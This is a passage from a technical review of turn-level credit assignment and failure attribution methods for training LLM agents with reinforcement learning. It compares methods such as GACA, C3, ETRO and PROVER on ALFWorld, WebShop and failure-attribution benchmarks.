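| 0.5 at every turn | 93.05% |
| 0.75 at every turn | 92.41% |
| 1 (local advantage only) | 84.60% |
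| Set by GACA's score | 96.88% |
| GACA's scores, shuffled among the turns of each attempt | 88.54% |

A constant half-and-half mixture accounts for about two thirds of the gain over trajectory credit alone, and adapting the weight adds another 3.8 points. Shuffling the scores did worse than using a constant weight, which suggests that it matters which turn gets which weight. This test is similar to the shuffled control in the experiments on even credit.

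However, the 3.8-point margin is about five tasks out of 128, and each model size has only one trained model. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports the best validation result from the regular evaluations over 300 updates. At update 150, the success rate was 92.19%, with a standard deviation of 3.88 points between evaluations of the same model. Repeating the training run several times would show how much of the margin is due to chance.

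### One baseline, several scores

Comparing these methods across papers is harder still. The table gives GiGPO's success rate with the same Qwen2.5 models, in percent.

| Where the GiGPO result appears | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, with standard deviation | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| Feng and colleagues, without it | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
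| ECPO paper | 87.5 | 90.8 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| AdaStep paper | – | 92.7 | – | 77.6 |
| HGPO paper, as GACA's quotes it | 93.3 | 95.6 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

The results in the last row were obtained with newer training software, a longer view of the agent's history and a limit of 30 steps on WebShop instead of 15. In that row, the smaller model scores 6.6 points higher on ALFWorld than in the original paper, with the same credit assignment. ECPO's improvement in the same column is 5.2 points. A new weighting rule may therefore beat an old published score because of the software, and only comparisons within one paper provide much evidence about the weights.

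The tests are also narrow. All of these papers rely on ALFWorld and WebShop, with models of at most 7 billion parameters. A program can match states exactly in both environments, which suits local comparisons, but ALFWorld leaves little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, a far larger model, solved 96% of ALFWorld tasks with prompting alone. It reached only 23% on WebShop, well below small models trained there, so WebShop scores may partly reflect familiarity with the site's conventions.

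### Weighting turns in distillation

The weights so far multiply an advantage based on the outcome. Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, weight the advice of a teacher instead. ATOD (Annealed Turn-aware On-policy Distillation), from June 2026, trains a small student on its own attempts, with a larger model that has already trained on the tasks as the teacher. A token in turn $k$ gets the advantage

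$$A = \alpha\, w_k \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{student}}} + \beta A^{\text{GRPO}}.$$

During training, $\alpha$ falls and $\beta$ rises, so the student first imitates the teacher and later learns more from its own results. The weight of a turn is

$$w_k = 1 - (1-\tilde d_k)(1-\tilde h_k),$$

where $\tilde d_k$ measures how far teacher and student disagree on that turn and $\tilde h_k$ how improbable the student finds its own response. Both run from 0 to 1 within each attempt. A turn with little disagreement (0.2) but high uncertainty (0.9) gets a weight of 0.92, and a turn that scores 0.1 on both gets 0.19.

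The second measure is included because disagreement between teacher and student becomes unreliable late in an attempt. Tan and colleagues found that the two disagreed less on later turns, even though the student was still uncertain. They suggest that once the student's mistakes have accumulated in the conversation, both models continue from the same bad situation and so look more alike than they should.

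Their ablations average six results, from three student sizes on ALFWorld and WebShop.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 83.86% |
| Weights from uncertainty only | 81.51% |
| No turn weights | 80.73% |
| Weights for single tokens instead of turns | 79.56% |
| Weights from disagreement only | 77.22% |
| Fixed balance of teacher and reward | 74.09% |

On these averages, the changing balance between teacher and reward has about three times the effect of the turn weights. But most of that effect comes from the smallest student on WebShop, whose result fell from 86.7% to 49.2% without the changing balance. Over the other five results, the changing balance adds 4.2 points and the turn weights add 3.6.

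Weighting by disagreement alone did worse than no weighting. This is further evidence that a teacher's disagreement is not enough to identify the faulty turns. Even the gain from the full weights is hard to interpret, because they can only reduce the distillation signal, which also shifts the balance towards the reward. The ablations don't include a run with every turn at the average weight, which would separate the effect of this shift from the effect of weighting turns differently.

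### Faulty actions inside successful attempts

When an attempt succeeds, outcome credit also rewards any mistakes the agent made along the way. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls this misguided reinforcement. Most methods for correcting failures miss it because they don't examine successful attempts. The paper studied two kinds of fault that a simple program can detect: invalid actions, such as a search call with a missing closing tag, and repeated or nearly repeated searches. In one PPO run on search questions, 29% of the 63,511 tokens in turns with such faults had a positive advantage.

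That figure alone doesn't show that training encourages the faults. The credit for a harmless repeated search should average out, as it should for any routine turn. Faults became rarer during training in the PPO runs, but they did not decline steadily with GDPO, a relative of GRPO that standardises each part of the reward separately. The GDPO result is better evidence of a problem.

Confidence-Guided Credit Correction (C3), published in October 2026, leaves the reward alone and edits the advantages afterwards. If a token belongs to a turn with a detected fault and its advantage $\hat A$ is positive, the new advantage is

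$$\tilde A = -c\,q\,\hat A.$$

Here $q$ is the severity of the fault (1, or 0.5 for a near repeat), and $c$ is the average probability the agent gave the faulty action's tokens. If the agent wrote an exact repeat with an average token probability of 0.9, an advantage of +1 becomes −0.9. All other tokens keep their credit, including tokens in faulty turns that already have a negative advantage.

| Method | Average over seven question sets | WebShop, best success rate |
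|---|---|---|
| PPO | 47.79% | 67.4% |
| PPO with penalties at faulty turns | 47.10% | 69.0% |
| PPO with C3 | 50.20% | 70.8% |
| GDPO | 48.37% | 68.8% |
| GDPO with C3 | 49.23% | 71.4% |

C3 can be compared directly with a reward penalty because both versions use the same detector. The penalty also lowers the returns of earlier turns, whereas C3 changes only the faulty turn. The version with penalties later fell from 69.0% to 11.2% on WebShop as the agent's reasoning grew until it ran out of space. PPO with C3 fell only from 66.2% to 60.8% over a comparable period.

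Fewer faults can't directly explain much of the gain on the questions, because after training PPO repeated searches on 0.16% of questions and C3 on 0.06%. About two thirds of the average improvement under PPO came from a single question set, on which ordinary PPO had fallen well below the model it started from. C3 avoided that fall, but it lowered the score on the same set when used with GDPO. The strength of the correction also mattered. Using each token's own probability for $c$, instead of the average over the action, reduced the final score from 50.57% to 45.21%, below the 47.61% of a run with no correction. Jian and colleagues don't report a run that reverses the same amount of credit on random turns, so part of the benefit could come from weakening the reward signal in general.

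C3 also corrects only the faults that its rules describe. The wrong click in the WebShop example and calling up the record of the mains-powered lamp are both valid actions that the agent takes only once, so neither would trigger the detector, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

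## Whether the faulty action can be found

No simple rule would detect the choice of the wrong lamp, so to correct it, a training program has to identify turn 4 from the record of the attempt or from further tests. The program also needs a definition of the fault. Researchers use several definitions, which give different results even for the ten-turn lamp exchange.

### What counts as the faulty action

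| Definition | Turn in the lamp exchange |
|---|---|
| The first mistake | 4 |
| Any action whose replacement could have led to success | 4 to 8 |
| The first step after which the agent never succeeds | 4 or 8, depending on the agent |
| The first action that puts the goal out of reach | 8 |
| The step where the failure becomes visible | 9 |

The second definition covers five turns because the agent could have gone back to the list of versions at any point before it submitted the exchange. At turn 5, for example, it could have done so instead of checking the stock. After turn 8 it is too late, because the shop allows one exchange per order.

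To get a single answer, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, take the earliest mistake whose correction would have changed the outcome. If $Z(\tau)$ is 1 for a failed attempt $\tau$ and 0 for a successful one, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the attempt with the mistake at turn $t$ corrected, the decisive error is at

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}.$$

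The turns before $t$ are unchanged in $\tau^{(t)}$, and all later actions are assumed to be correct. This assumption matters when an attempt contains two faults.

Some failures result from two mistakes together. If the customer would have objected to the full product name, the exchange failed because the agent chose the wrong lamp at turn 4 and then described it vaguely at turn 7. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure, and the formula selects turn 4 only because it came first.

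In other attempts, each fault is enough by itself to cause the failure. Suppose the customer also gave a new delivery address, and the agent submitted the exchange with the old one. Correcting only the lamp or only the address would still leave the other wrong, so no single action counts as the cause when everything else stays the same. The formula still picks turn 4, because it assumes that the agent would then get the address right. A test in which the agent itself carries on after the correction, like the one in CSO, would pick turn 4 only if the agent happened to use the new address this time.

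*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that one correction must rescue the task. Instead, a step counts if it was wrong given what came before, stayed uncorrected and contributed to the failure. Both faults then count in either example, although annotators must judge what "contributed" means. Attempts often contain several faults. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that 81% of the 143 records in the TRAIL benchmark have more than one marked error, and the average is four.

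Naagarajan and Streif also measured how often an agent's action makes the goal unreachable. In each failed attempt on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, they looked for the earliest database change after which the reference solution could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task could still be completed. With the same agent, the share was 2.3% in retail tasks and 36.4% in airline tasks. It was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

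Despite these figures, most failures on τ-bench may still offer something to correct. An agent that gives up at turn 8 should have continued, and turn 8 is a sensible place to tell it so. But the choice of which step to label is then a matter of convention. On three groups of τ-bench failures, a rule that always names the last step matched the labels in 67% to 96% of cases. GPT-4o did worse than this rule because it tended to name an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. Another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, improved from 41% to 85% on one group after the researchers told it which convention the labels followed. A low score can therefore mean that the judge and the annotators followed different conventions.

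### How often models find the labelled step

The standard test is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues built from 184 failed attempts at research questions by teams of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive errors and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Averaged over short and long logs, the best of three prompting methods with GPT-4o found the exact step in 14.2% of cases, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

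*Scope Delineation Before Localization*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Sun, Li and colleagues, describes a method that narrows the search by flagging a few suspicious steps, such as a repeated command or an agent acting outside its role. It then gives GPT-4o the whole log with those steps marked. This raised accuracy considerably, but on short logs the choice of steps made little difference. Flagging random steps gave 40 correct answers out of 126, compared with 42 for the steps the method chose. The choice mattered more on long logs.

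Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that newer models do much better with ordinary prompts. The percentages they report imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% |
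| Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o, random steps flagged | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o, suspicious steps flagged | 33.3% | 27.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored 52.7% on short and long logs together using the model GLM-5.2, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven earlier methods using the same model. DeFA first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps. It then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and checks whether a feasible correction there would have made the task succeed. In one log, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, a second agent left out one film when comparing two lists, and the final answer was one too low. DeFA identified the comparison as the faulty step, as the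 annotators had.

These scores reflect real skill, because the best fixed rule on Who&When, always naming the first step or always naming the last, is right only 12% to 16% of the time. But even the best method misses the exact step in almost half its attempts. Many wrong answers are close. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log in a single prompt, it named the exact step in 17.9% of cases and came within one step in 46.7%. A near miss may be good enough for a person debugging the system, but a training program that corrects one turn needs the exact one.

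On 300 attempts from a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA reached 80.3%, and a single prompt with the same model reached 69.7%. The benchmark's developers created its errors artificially, by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the agent continue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) showed that such errors can be easy to detect. They trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, so it can't compare steps. It still found the injected error in 95% of attempts by one agent system and 100% by another.

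The AFTraj benchmark contains injected errors and natural ones, which agents made on their own. The table gives the share of each kind that three methods located.

| Method | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The language models found a little over half of the natural errors, roughly matching the best results on Who&When. The classifier's success hardly carried over to these errors. There were only 55 natural failures, and they came from a different mix of tasks, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole difference.

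Yeh and colleagues looked for faulty steps without using a judge. They trained a small network on about 100 successful attempts at tool-calling tasks, with no labelled errors. The network learns how a language model's internal activations change from step to step during these attempts, then flags the steps of a failed attempt that depart most from this pattern. On failures from the same benchmark, its F1 score was 0.435, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that were faulty with the share of faulty steps that were flagged. The network took about a second per attempt instead of 40. However, a standard anomaly detector that examined each step separately scored 0.411, so most of the advantage came from looking for unusual steps rather than from modelling their order.

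On Who&When, the three steps the network ranked as most unusual included the step labelled as faulty in 45.1% of attempts. GPT-5, which could also name several steps, included it in 27.5%. If an agent often picks the wrong lamp, that mistake may not look unusual, so a search for unusual steps could easily miss turn 4.

A model's activations may also contain information about errors that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of small open models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifiers located 47.6% of the errors in short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The classifiers were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so they may partly have learned superficial cues of the kind Xu and Gao describe.

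### Searching by halving

Another way to locate an error is to rerun the rest of the task. *Math-Shepherd* did this from every step of a mathematics solution. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of reruns with OmegaPRM, which repeatedly halves the part of the solution that could contain the first error.

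Suppose a solution has 16 steps and the first error is at step 11.

1. The program keeps steps 1 to 8, and the model finishes the solution several times. At least one attempt succeeds, so the error comes later.
2. It keeps steps 1 to 12. Every attempt fails, so the error is in steps 9 to 12.
3. It keeps steps 1 to 10. An attempt succeeds, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. It keeps steps 1 to 11. Every attempt fails, so the error is at step 11.

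This takes four rounds instead of 16. With $k$ continuations per round and $M$ steps, the number of continuations falls from $kM$ to about $k\log_2 M$. Luo and colleagues used the method to collect more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

The halving search assumes that its tests make no mistakes, which is optimistic. If the model solves the problem 25% of the time from a sound beginning, all eight continuations in a test will fail with probability $0.75^8$, about 10%. The search then moves to the earlier half and blames a correct step. If the real error is at step 16, all four tests start from sound beginnings, and the chance that none misleads the search is only $0.9^4$, about 66%. The opposite mistake happens when a continuation succeeds despite an earlier error. In mathematics this is usually luck, but an agent can notice a mistake and correct it. Halving therefore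 finds an agent's first irrecoverable step, which may come after its first mistake.

The search also requires a way to return to the middle of an attempt. For a mathematics problem, the state to restore is just the question and the text so far, so copying the text is enough. At turn 4 of the lamp exchange, the state also includes the shop's database, the agent's login and what the customer knows. A program can save copies of all this at every turn, or start over and repeat the recorded actions. Repeating them works only if the same actions always produce the same results.

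Liang and colleagues, who use halving on agents' attempts, assume that an attempt can be rerun from an earlier step. That is reasonable for their mathematics, science and coding tasks. But a live website may have changed since the first attempt, and an agent can't unsend an email or have the same conversation again with a real customer. Yeh and colleagues consider tests of this kind impractical in most settings, partly for this reason and partly because of the computation they require. Even in a suitable environment, Liang and colleagues keep to a fixed budget by searching only one failed attempt per cycle, the one in which the model's uncertainty rose most after tool calls.

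Halving takes less compute if a model reads the finished log and judges which half contains the mistake, with no new attempts. Deng and colleagues found that this method located the exact step in 31.5% to 37.5% of Who&When logs, depending on the model. It needs no environment, but it relies on the model's judgment in every round, and a wrong choice can't be undone.

### Feedback on each stage of a robot's task

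A learner may also find the fault by itself if the feedback shows what happened at each stage. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a coding agent, Claude Opus 5. The agent wrote a program for a simulated robot, received a report on how the robot performed, and revised the code. One kind of report gave only the result of the whole attempt, another covered every motion, and a third covered every skill, which is a stage such as locating or grasping an object. The table gives success rates in percent on arrangements of objects that the agent hadn't worked on.

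| Task | Whole attempt | Each motion | Each skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging up a tool | 7 | 45 | 90 |
| Meshing gears | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Packing syringes | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| Inserting a USB-C plug | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Routing a cable | 17 | 0 | 27 |

The robot missed the hook when hanging up the wrench. Given a report on the whole attempt, the agent kept repairing the code for the final reach, but the fault was an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Reports on motions didn't cover that estimate, because locating an object isn't a motion. Reports on skills included the values that each stage returned, so the agent could trace the miss to the wrong estimate.

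The simplest report worked best with the syringes, and more detailed feedback lowered the success rate from 90% to 50%. A syringe lying across the opening of its container already showed what had gone wrong.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the detailed reports also contained more information. Its learner edits code, so there is no gradient to dilute. But the study shows that a lot can depend on whether the learner can trace a visible failure to an earlier cause. That ability varies between models. In a separate comparison with the same kind of feedback, Claude Opus 5 improved from 45% to 74% over two rounds, while GPT-6 Astra went from 43% to 48%.

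### What a wrong diagnosis does to training

Suppose a reviewing model picks turn 4 of the lamp exchange with probability $q$ and some other turn $j$ with probability $p_j$. If a correction at turn $t$ produces an average update $u_t$, a method that corrects one turn per failure has the average update

$$q\,u_4 + \sum_{j \neq 4} p_j u_j.$$

At $q = 0.5$, the useful part is half as large as it would be with perfect diagnoses, and more training can make up for that. If the reviewer blames different turns in different attempts and gives unrelated advice each time, the part from wrong diagnoses is mostly noise. If the reviewer always blames turn 9, that part is a bias, which more data doesn't remove. The coding agent in the robotics study made this kind of consistent error when it kept repairing the final reach.

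A reviewer trained on labelled failures could develop this kind of consistent error without anyone noticing. Xu and Gao fine-tuned four judges on data in which the agent's recorded reasoning happened to stop at the injected error. The judges scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, although the error hadn't moved. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points. An agent's writing style changes as it learns, so a cue that works early in training may be gone later.

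Even a correct diagnosis can lead to bad training if the program treats everything after the error as wrong. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, point out that this penalises attempts to repair the damage. They propose a second judge that decides whether each later message helped the task recover. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments to support it.

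Yang and colleagues also argue that occasional wrong labels do limited harm in their scheme for successful attempts, because a label only moves credit among one agent's own messages. With $k$ messages, the share of message $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{k} + \lambda\,(s_t - \bar s),$$

where the label $s_t$ is −1, 0 or +1, $\bar s$ is the average label and $\lambda$ is at most 0.5. The shares always add up to 1. But suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a judge wrongly gives one of ten neutral messages a label of +1. That message's share rises from 10% to 55%, and each of the others falls to 5%. Keeping the total fixed prevents runaway rewards but still leaves a lot of room for misplaced credit.

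Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past attempts into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis. A faulty diagnosis may do less harm in written instructions than in training, though, because an agent can disregard a lesson that doesn't fit the situation, while a gradient update changes the weights regardless.

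### When two models pick the same turn

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often compare one model's choice of the faulty action with another's, as Yeo and colleagues did for HINT-SD. How strong this evidence is when the models agree depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two judges each find the faulty turn in half of all ten-turn attempts, independently of each other. Both are right in 25% of attempts. If a mistaken judge picks one of the other nine turns at random, both pick the same wrong turn in only 2.8% of attempts, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. If a mistaken judge instead always picks turn 9, where the customer complains, both pick the same wrong turn in 25% of attempts. When they agree, they are then right only half the time, which is no better than one judge alone.

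Real judges share some tendencies. GPT-4o and Mistral-Small-24B come from different companies, but on the τ-bench failures both tended to name early causes where the labels marked the point at which the agent gave up. Agreement between them would therefore have been little evidence that either matched the labels.

Judges that work in different ways may provide better evidence. On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and the word classifier each located 82 of the 163 errors, but only 36 of these were the same, compared with about 41 expected if their successes were independent. Xu and Gao don't report how often the two methods chose the same wrong step, so we can't tell how often they are right when they agree.

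The experts who labelled Who&When disagreed on some of the uncertain cases and settled them by discussion. The final labels are therefore a consensus about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which CSO's check tests directly.

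## Whether the place of feedback matters when its amount is equal

Finding turn 4 helps a training program only if feedback there teaches the agent more than the same amount of feedback on another turn. Most comparisons can't show whether it does, because they change the place and the amount together. A method that corrects one turn of the failed lamp exchange trains on a tenth as many turns as a method that corrects all ten. If it does better, the reason may be that it corrected the right turn, or only that it didn't train on the other nine. Comparing it with a method that corrects one random turn would help show which explanation is right.

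Even when the number of corrected turns is equal, the amount of feedback may not be. In distillation, the size of an update depends on how far the feedback shifts the teacher, and a note about lamp versions will probably shift it more at turn 4 than at turn 1. Moving the note from turn 4 to turn 1 can therefore shrink the update. Numerical credit is easier to control, because moving a number from one turn to another keeps the total the same. A fair test should also use the same attempts and leave the outcome reward on the other turns unchanged.

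Zhou and colleagues used such a test, the shuffled control, and found that giving credit to random turns did no worse than giving it to the turns that made progress. They recommend the control for any claim that choosing which turns get credit helps. Three other studies published between August and October 2026 also moved feedback to different places, but in most of their comparisons the place mattered.

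### Workflow advice before the error and a correction at it

The most direct test is from Huang and Zhu (October 2026). Their method, ETRO, keeps the GRPO advantage on every turn and adds two kinds of written advice. After each attempt, a separate 27-billion-parameter model, called the writer, reads the full record and the outcome. It always writes a short workflow for the task, such as "compare every feature the customer named before choosing a version". If the attempt failed, the writer also looks for the earliest decisive error that the agent never fixed and writes a correction for that turn, covering the decision, its consequence and a better action.

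An error that the agent later repaired doesn't count as decisive, even if the attempt then failed for another reason. If the writer can't confidently identify a decisive error, it names none, and the workflow advice applies to the whole attempt.

The training program scores the agent's old text again with the advice in the prompt. Let $\Delta^+$ be the change in a token's log-probability with the workflow, and $\Delta^-$ the change with the correction. If the writer places the error at turn $k$, the advantage of a token in turn $t$ of a failed attempt is

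$$A = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda \times \begin{cases} \Delta^+ & \text{if } t < k, \\ \Delta^- & \text{if } t = k, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > k. \end{cases}$$

In the lamp exchange, turns 1 to 3 get workflow advice, turn 4 gets the correction, and turns 5 to 10 keep only their GRPO advantage of −0.58. Successful attempts get workflow advice on every turn.

The weight $\lambda$ is only 0.001, so a correction that lowers the log-probability of the mains lamp by 2.0 would change the advantage at turn 4 from −0.58 to −0.582. In a group where every attempt fails, this small term is the only signal, but it is still surprising that it could produce effects as large as those below.

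Huang and Zhu chose these boundaries after measuring where the advice correlated with the quality of the agent's actions. They estimated quality much as GiGPO does, by comparing the returns of different actions in the same state. The drop from 0.59 to 0.01 mentioned earlier was for workflow advice. For corrections, the correlation fell from 0.46 at the error to −0.05 afterwards.

Some of this drop may come from how quality is measured. After a decisive error, most attempts that pass through the same state probably fail whatever the agent does there, so every action looks about equally good. The correlation would then be low even if the advice were sound. The training experiments don't have this problem.

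### Moving a single correction

To test placement, Huang and Zhu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop. The writer produced a correction for the diagnosed error, and the program applied it at the turn with the error, at a random earlier turn or at a random later one. The text and the number of corrected turns were the same in all three cases. The table adds results from three related runs, all on the same 500 test tasks.

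| Advice added to GRPO | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Correction at the diagnosed error | 80.8% |
| Correction at a random earlier turn | 75.4% |
| Correction at a random later turn | 71.8% |
| Workflow advice up to the error, no correction | 77.6% |
| Workflow advice up to a random turn, correction at that turn | 72.8% |
| None | 62.0% |

The agent solved 27 fewer of the 500 tasks when the correction was moved to an earlier turn, and 45 fewer when it was moved to a later one. Both versions also did worse than the run with no correction, so a misplaced correction seems to do harm. A plausible reason is that written advice that suits turn 4 can push the agent towards something that no longer fits at turn 9.

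The run with a random boundary both puts the correction on the wrong turn and stops the workflow advice too early or too late. Its result lies between those for early and late corrections, so the misplaced correction may account for most of the drop in success. On ALFWorld, the random boundary lowered success from 79.1% to 73.1%.

Huang and Zhu also varied the amount of advice after the error while keeping everything before the error the same. In one series, the workflow advice resumed after the error, and in the other, the correction continued to the end of the attempt.

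| Strength of advice after the error | Workflow | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One quarter | 79.0% | 76.6% |
| One half | 78.4% | 74.4% |
| Full | 77.6% | 72.2% |

Every increase in the amount of advice lowered the success rate. The program divided the loss by the same number of tokens in every run, so the correction at turn $k$ kept its full weight. A reduced weight on that correction therefore can't explain the decline. The extra advice must have added noise or pushed the agent in the wrong direction.

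Continuing the correction to the end of the attempt, with the correct placement still included, gave 72.2%. Correcting only one random later turn did about as badly, at 71.8%. It's unclear why one misplaced turn should do as much harm as many, though chance in training may be part of the answer.

Huang and Zhu report no repeated training seeds or confidence intervals. With 500 tasks, the difference between two runs has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points from the choice of tasks alone. The 9.0-point gap between feedback at the diagnosed error and feedback at a later turn is well beyond that. The 5.4-point gap for an earlier turn is borderline, and the 3.2 points gained by adding a correction in the right place could be chance. Differences between training runs would add to this uncertainty. The results are consistent in direction, which is some reassurance.

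ETRO's lead over competing methods is weaker evidence. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 85.8% on WebShop and 97.0% on ALFWorld, the best results in the paper's main table. But Huang and Zhu took every other score in that table from earlier papers, which used their own training set-ups.

### Recovery after a mistake

Advice after an error might be worth keeping if it taught the agent to recover. To test this, Huang and Zhu took WebShop tasks that the agents hadn't trained on and made one plausible mistake in each, always one that an agent could still repair. Three trained agents then continued from the same point without advice.

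| Advice after the error during training | Recovered | First action continued the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None (ETRO) | 63.8% | 23.7% |
| Workflow | 54.6% | 33.9% |
| Correction | 49.2% | 40.6% |

The agent that had received no advice after errors recovered most often. This is evidence against the idea that a hindsight teacher shows the student how to recover, at least when the advice concerns the whole task or an earlier decision. Advice written for the situation after the mistake could still help. In the lamp exchange, it might read "the product record shows a mains-powered lamp, so go back to the list", which suits turn 5 much better than a correction written for turn 4.

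The placement test also depends on whether the writer found the right turn. Five people each read 20 failed WebShop attempts and recorded where the agent had gone wrong. A language model, GPT-5.6 sol, then compared the writer's output with their answers. The writer's choice of turn matched theirs exactly in 84% of attempts and was acceptable in 92%. GPT-5.6 sol also rated 90% of the corrections valid.

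That is much better than the roughly 50% accuracy that models reach on natural errors in other benchmarks. WebShop attempts have at most 15 turns and a single agent, which probably makes the errors easier to find. Only one person read each attempt, so the audit doesn't show how often people would disagree. If its figures are right, about one correction in six was misplaced even in ETRO's best run, so perfect placement might do somewhat better.

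### Extra credit for part of a successful attempt

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) work with successful attempts and numerical credit in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PROVER, adds a bonus to GRPO in three steps.

1. In a group of eight attempts with one to three successes, the program picks the shortest success. A judge model reads it in full, together with previews of the failures, and can search the failures for more detail. It looks for a mistake that several failed attempts share, then proposes the shortest stretch of the successful attempt that avoids it, at most four turns long.
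2. The program restores the environment to the points just before and just after that stretch. From each point, the current agent finishes the task eight times. The difference between the two success rates, $\hat\Delta$, estimates how much the stretch helped.
3. If $\hat\Delta$ is positive, the program adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token the agent wrote in the stretch. All other tokens in the group keep their ordinary advantage.

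Suppose two of eight lamp exchanges succeed. PROVER's version of GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so each success gets +0.75 on every turn. The judge proposes turn 4 of one success, where the agent picked the battery lamp. The agent succeeds in about a quarter of the continuations that start just before that turn and in all of those that start just after it. The difference, about 0.75, is the estimated effect of turn 4, and adding it doubles the credit for that turn.

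If the judge proposes the account lookup instead, the true difference is zero. With only eight continuations from each point, the estimate would still be positive about 39% of the time, and because the program ignores negative estimates, these errors don't cancel out. But the average bonus would be only about 0.08. The judge's proposal therefore determines where the program tests, but doesn't directly affect the size of the credit. CSO also uses continuations to check proposed corrections, but it doesn't run any from the original state for comparison, so a lucky run can more easily produce a wrong result.

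Jung and colleagues trained two models for 100 steps and compared PROVER with several controls. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. SearchQA is a set of 400 questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% |
| PROVER, random stretch | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
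| PROVER, stretch chosen by the judge | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

In the second row, GRPO gets as many additional attempts as PROVER uses for its continuations. These barely changed the average for this model or the 2-billion-parameter one, so extra experience alone doesn't explain PROVER's gain. The random version keeps the verification step and the bonus rule but chooses a stretch of one to four turns at random. The benefit disappeared without an informed choice of where to test, as the random version averaged 59.7%, compared with 60.1% for GRPO and 64.4% for full PROVER.

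The random version doesn't give the same amount of credit as the judge's version. On SearchQA, 62.5% of the judge's proposals received a bonus, compared with 19.5% of the random ones. Random stretches were longer, averaging 2.38 turns compared with 1.18 for the judge's, which narrows the gap. If the accepted stretches were of average length, each of the judge's proposals led to about 0.74 credited turns and each random one to about 0.46. A stricter test would move the judge's bonuses to random turns in the same attempts.

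The difference could also be due partly to chance, because the reported spread comes from three evaluations of the same trained model, with no repeated training runs. PROVER beat the random version by about 6 games on ALFWorld, 27 tasks on WebShop and 17 questions on SearchQA. Its results also depended on the judge. On SearchQA, it scored 47.0% with the standard judge, GPT-5.4-mini, but 43.8% with the larger GPT-5.4, only one point above random choice. Still, it beat random choice in all three environments with each of four different judges, so luck is less likely to explain the whole difference.

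### Keeping the total credit exactly equal

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, come closest to a fair test of numerical credit over a full training run. Their method, FACTOR, trains a small addition to the model to estimate $V(x_t)$, the expected score before turn $t$. It learns from short continuations that the program starts at two points in an attempt. The credit for an action is the change in expected score that follows it, plus any reward $r_t$ received at that turn:

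$$A_t = r_t + V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t).$$

Adding up these credits cancels every intermediate estimate, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total therefore equals the advantage of the whole attempt, even when the estimates are poor. In a failed lamp exchange with perfect estimates, turn 4 gets −0.25 and the other turns get zero.

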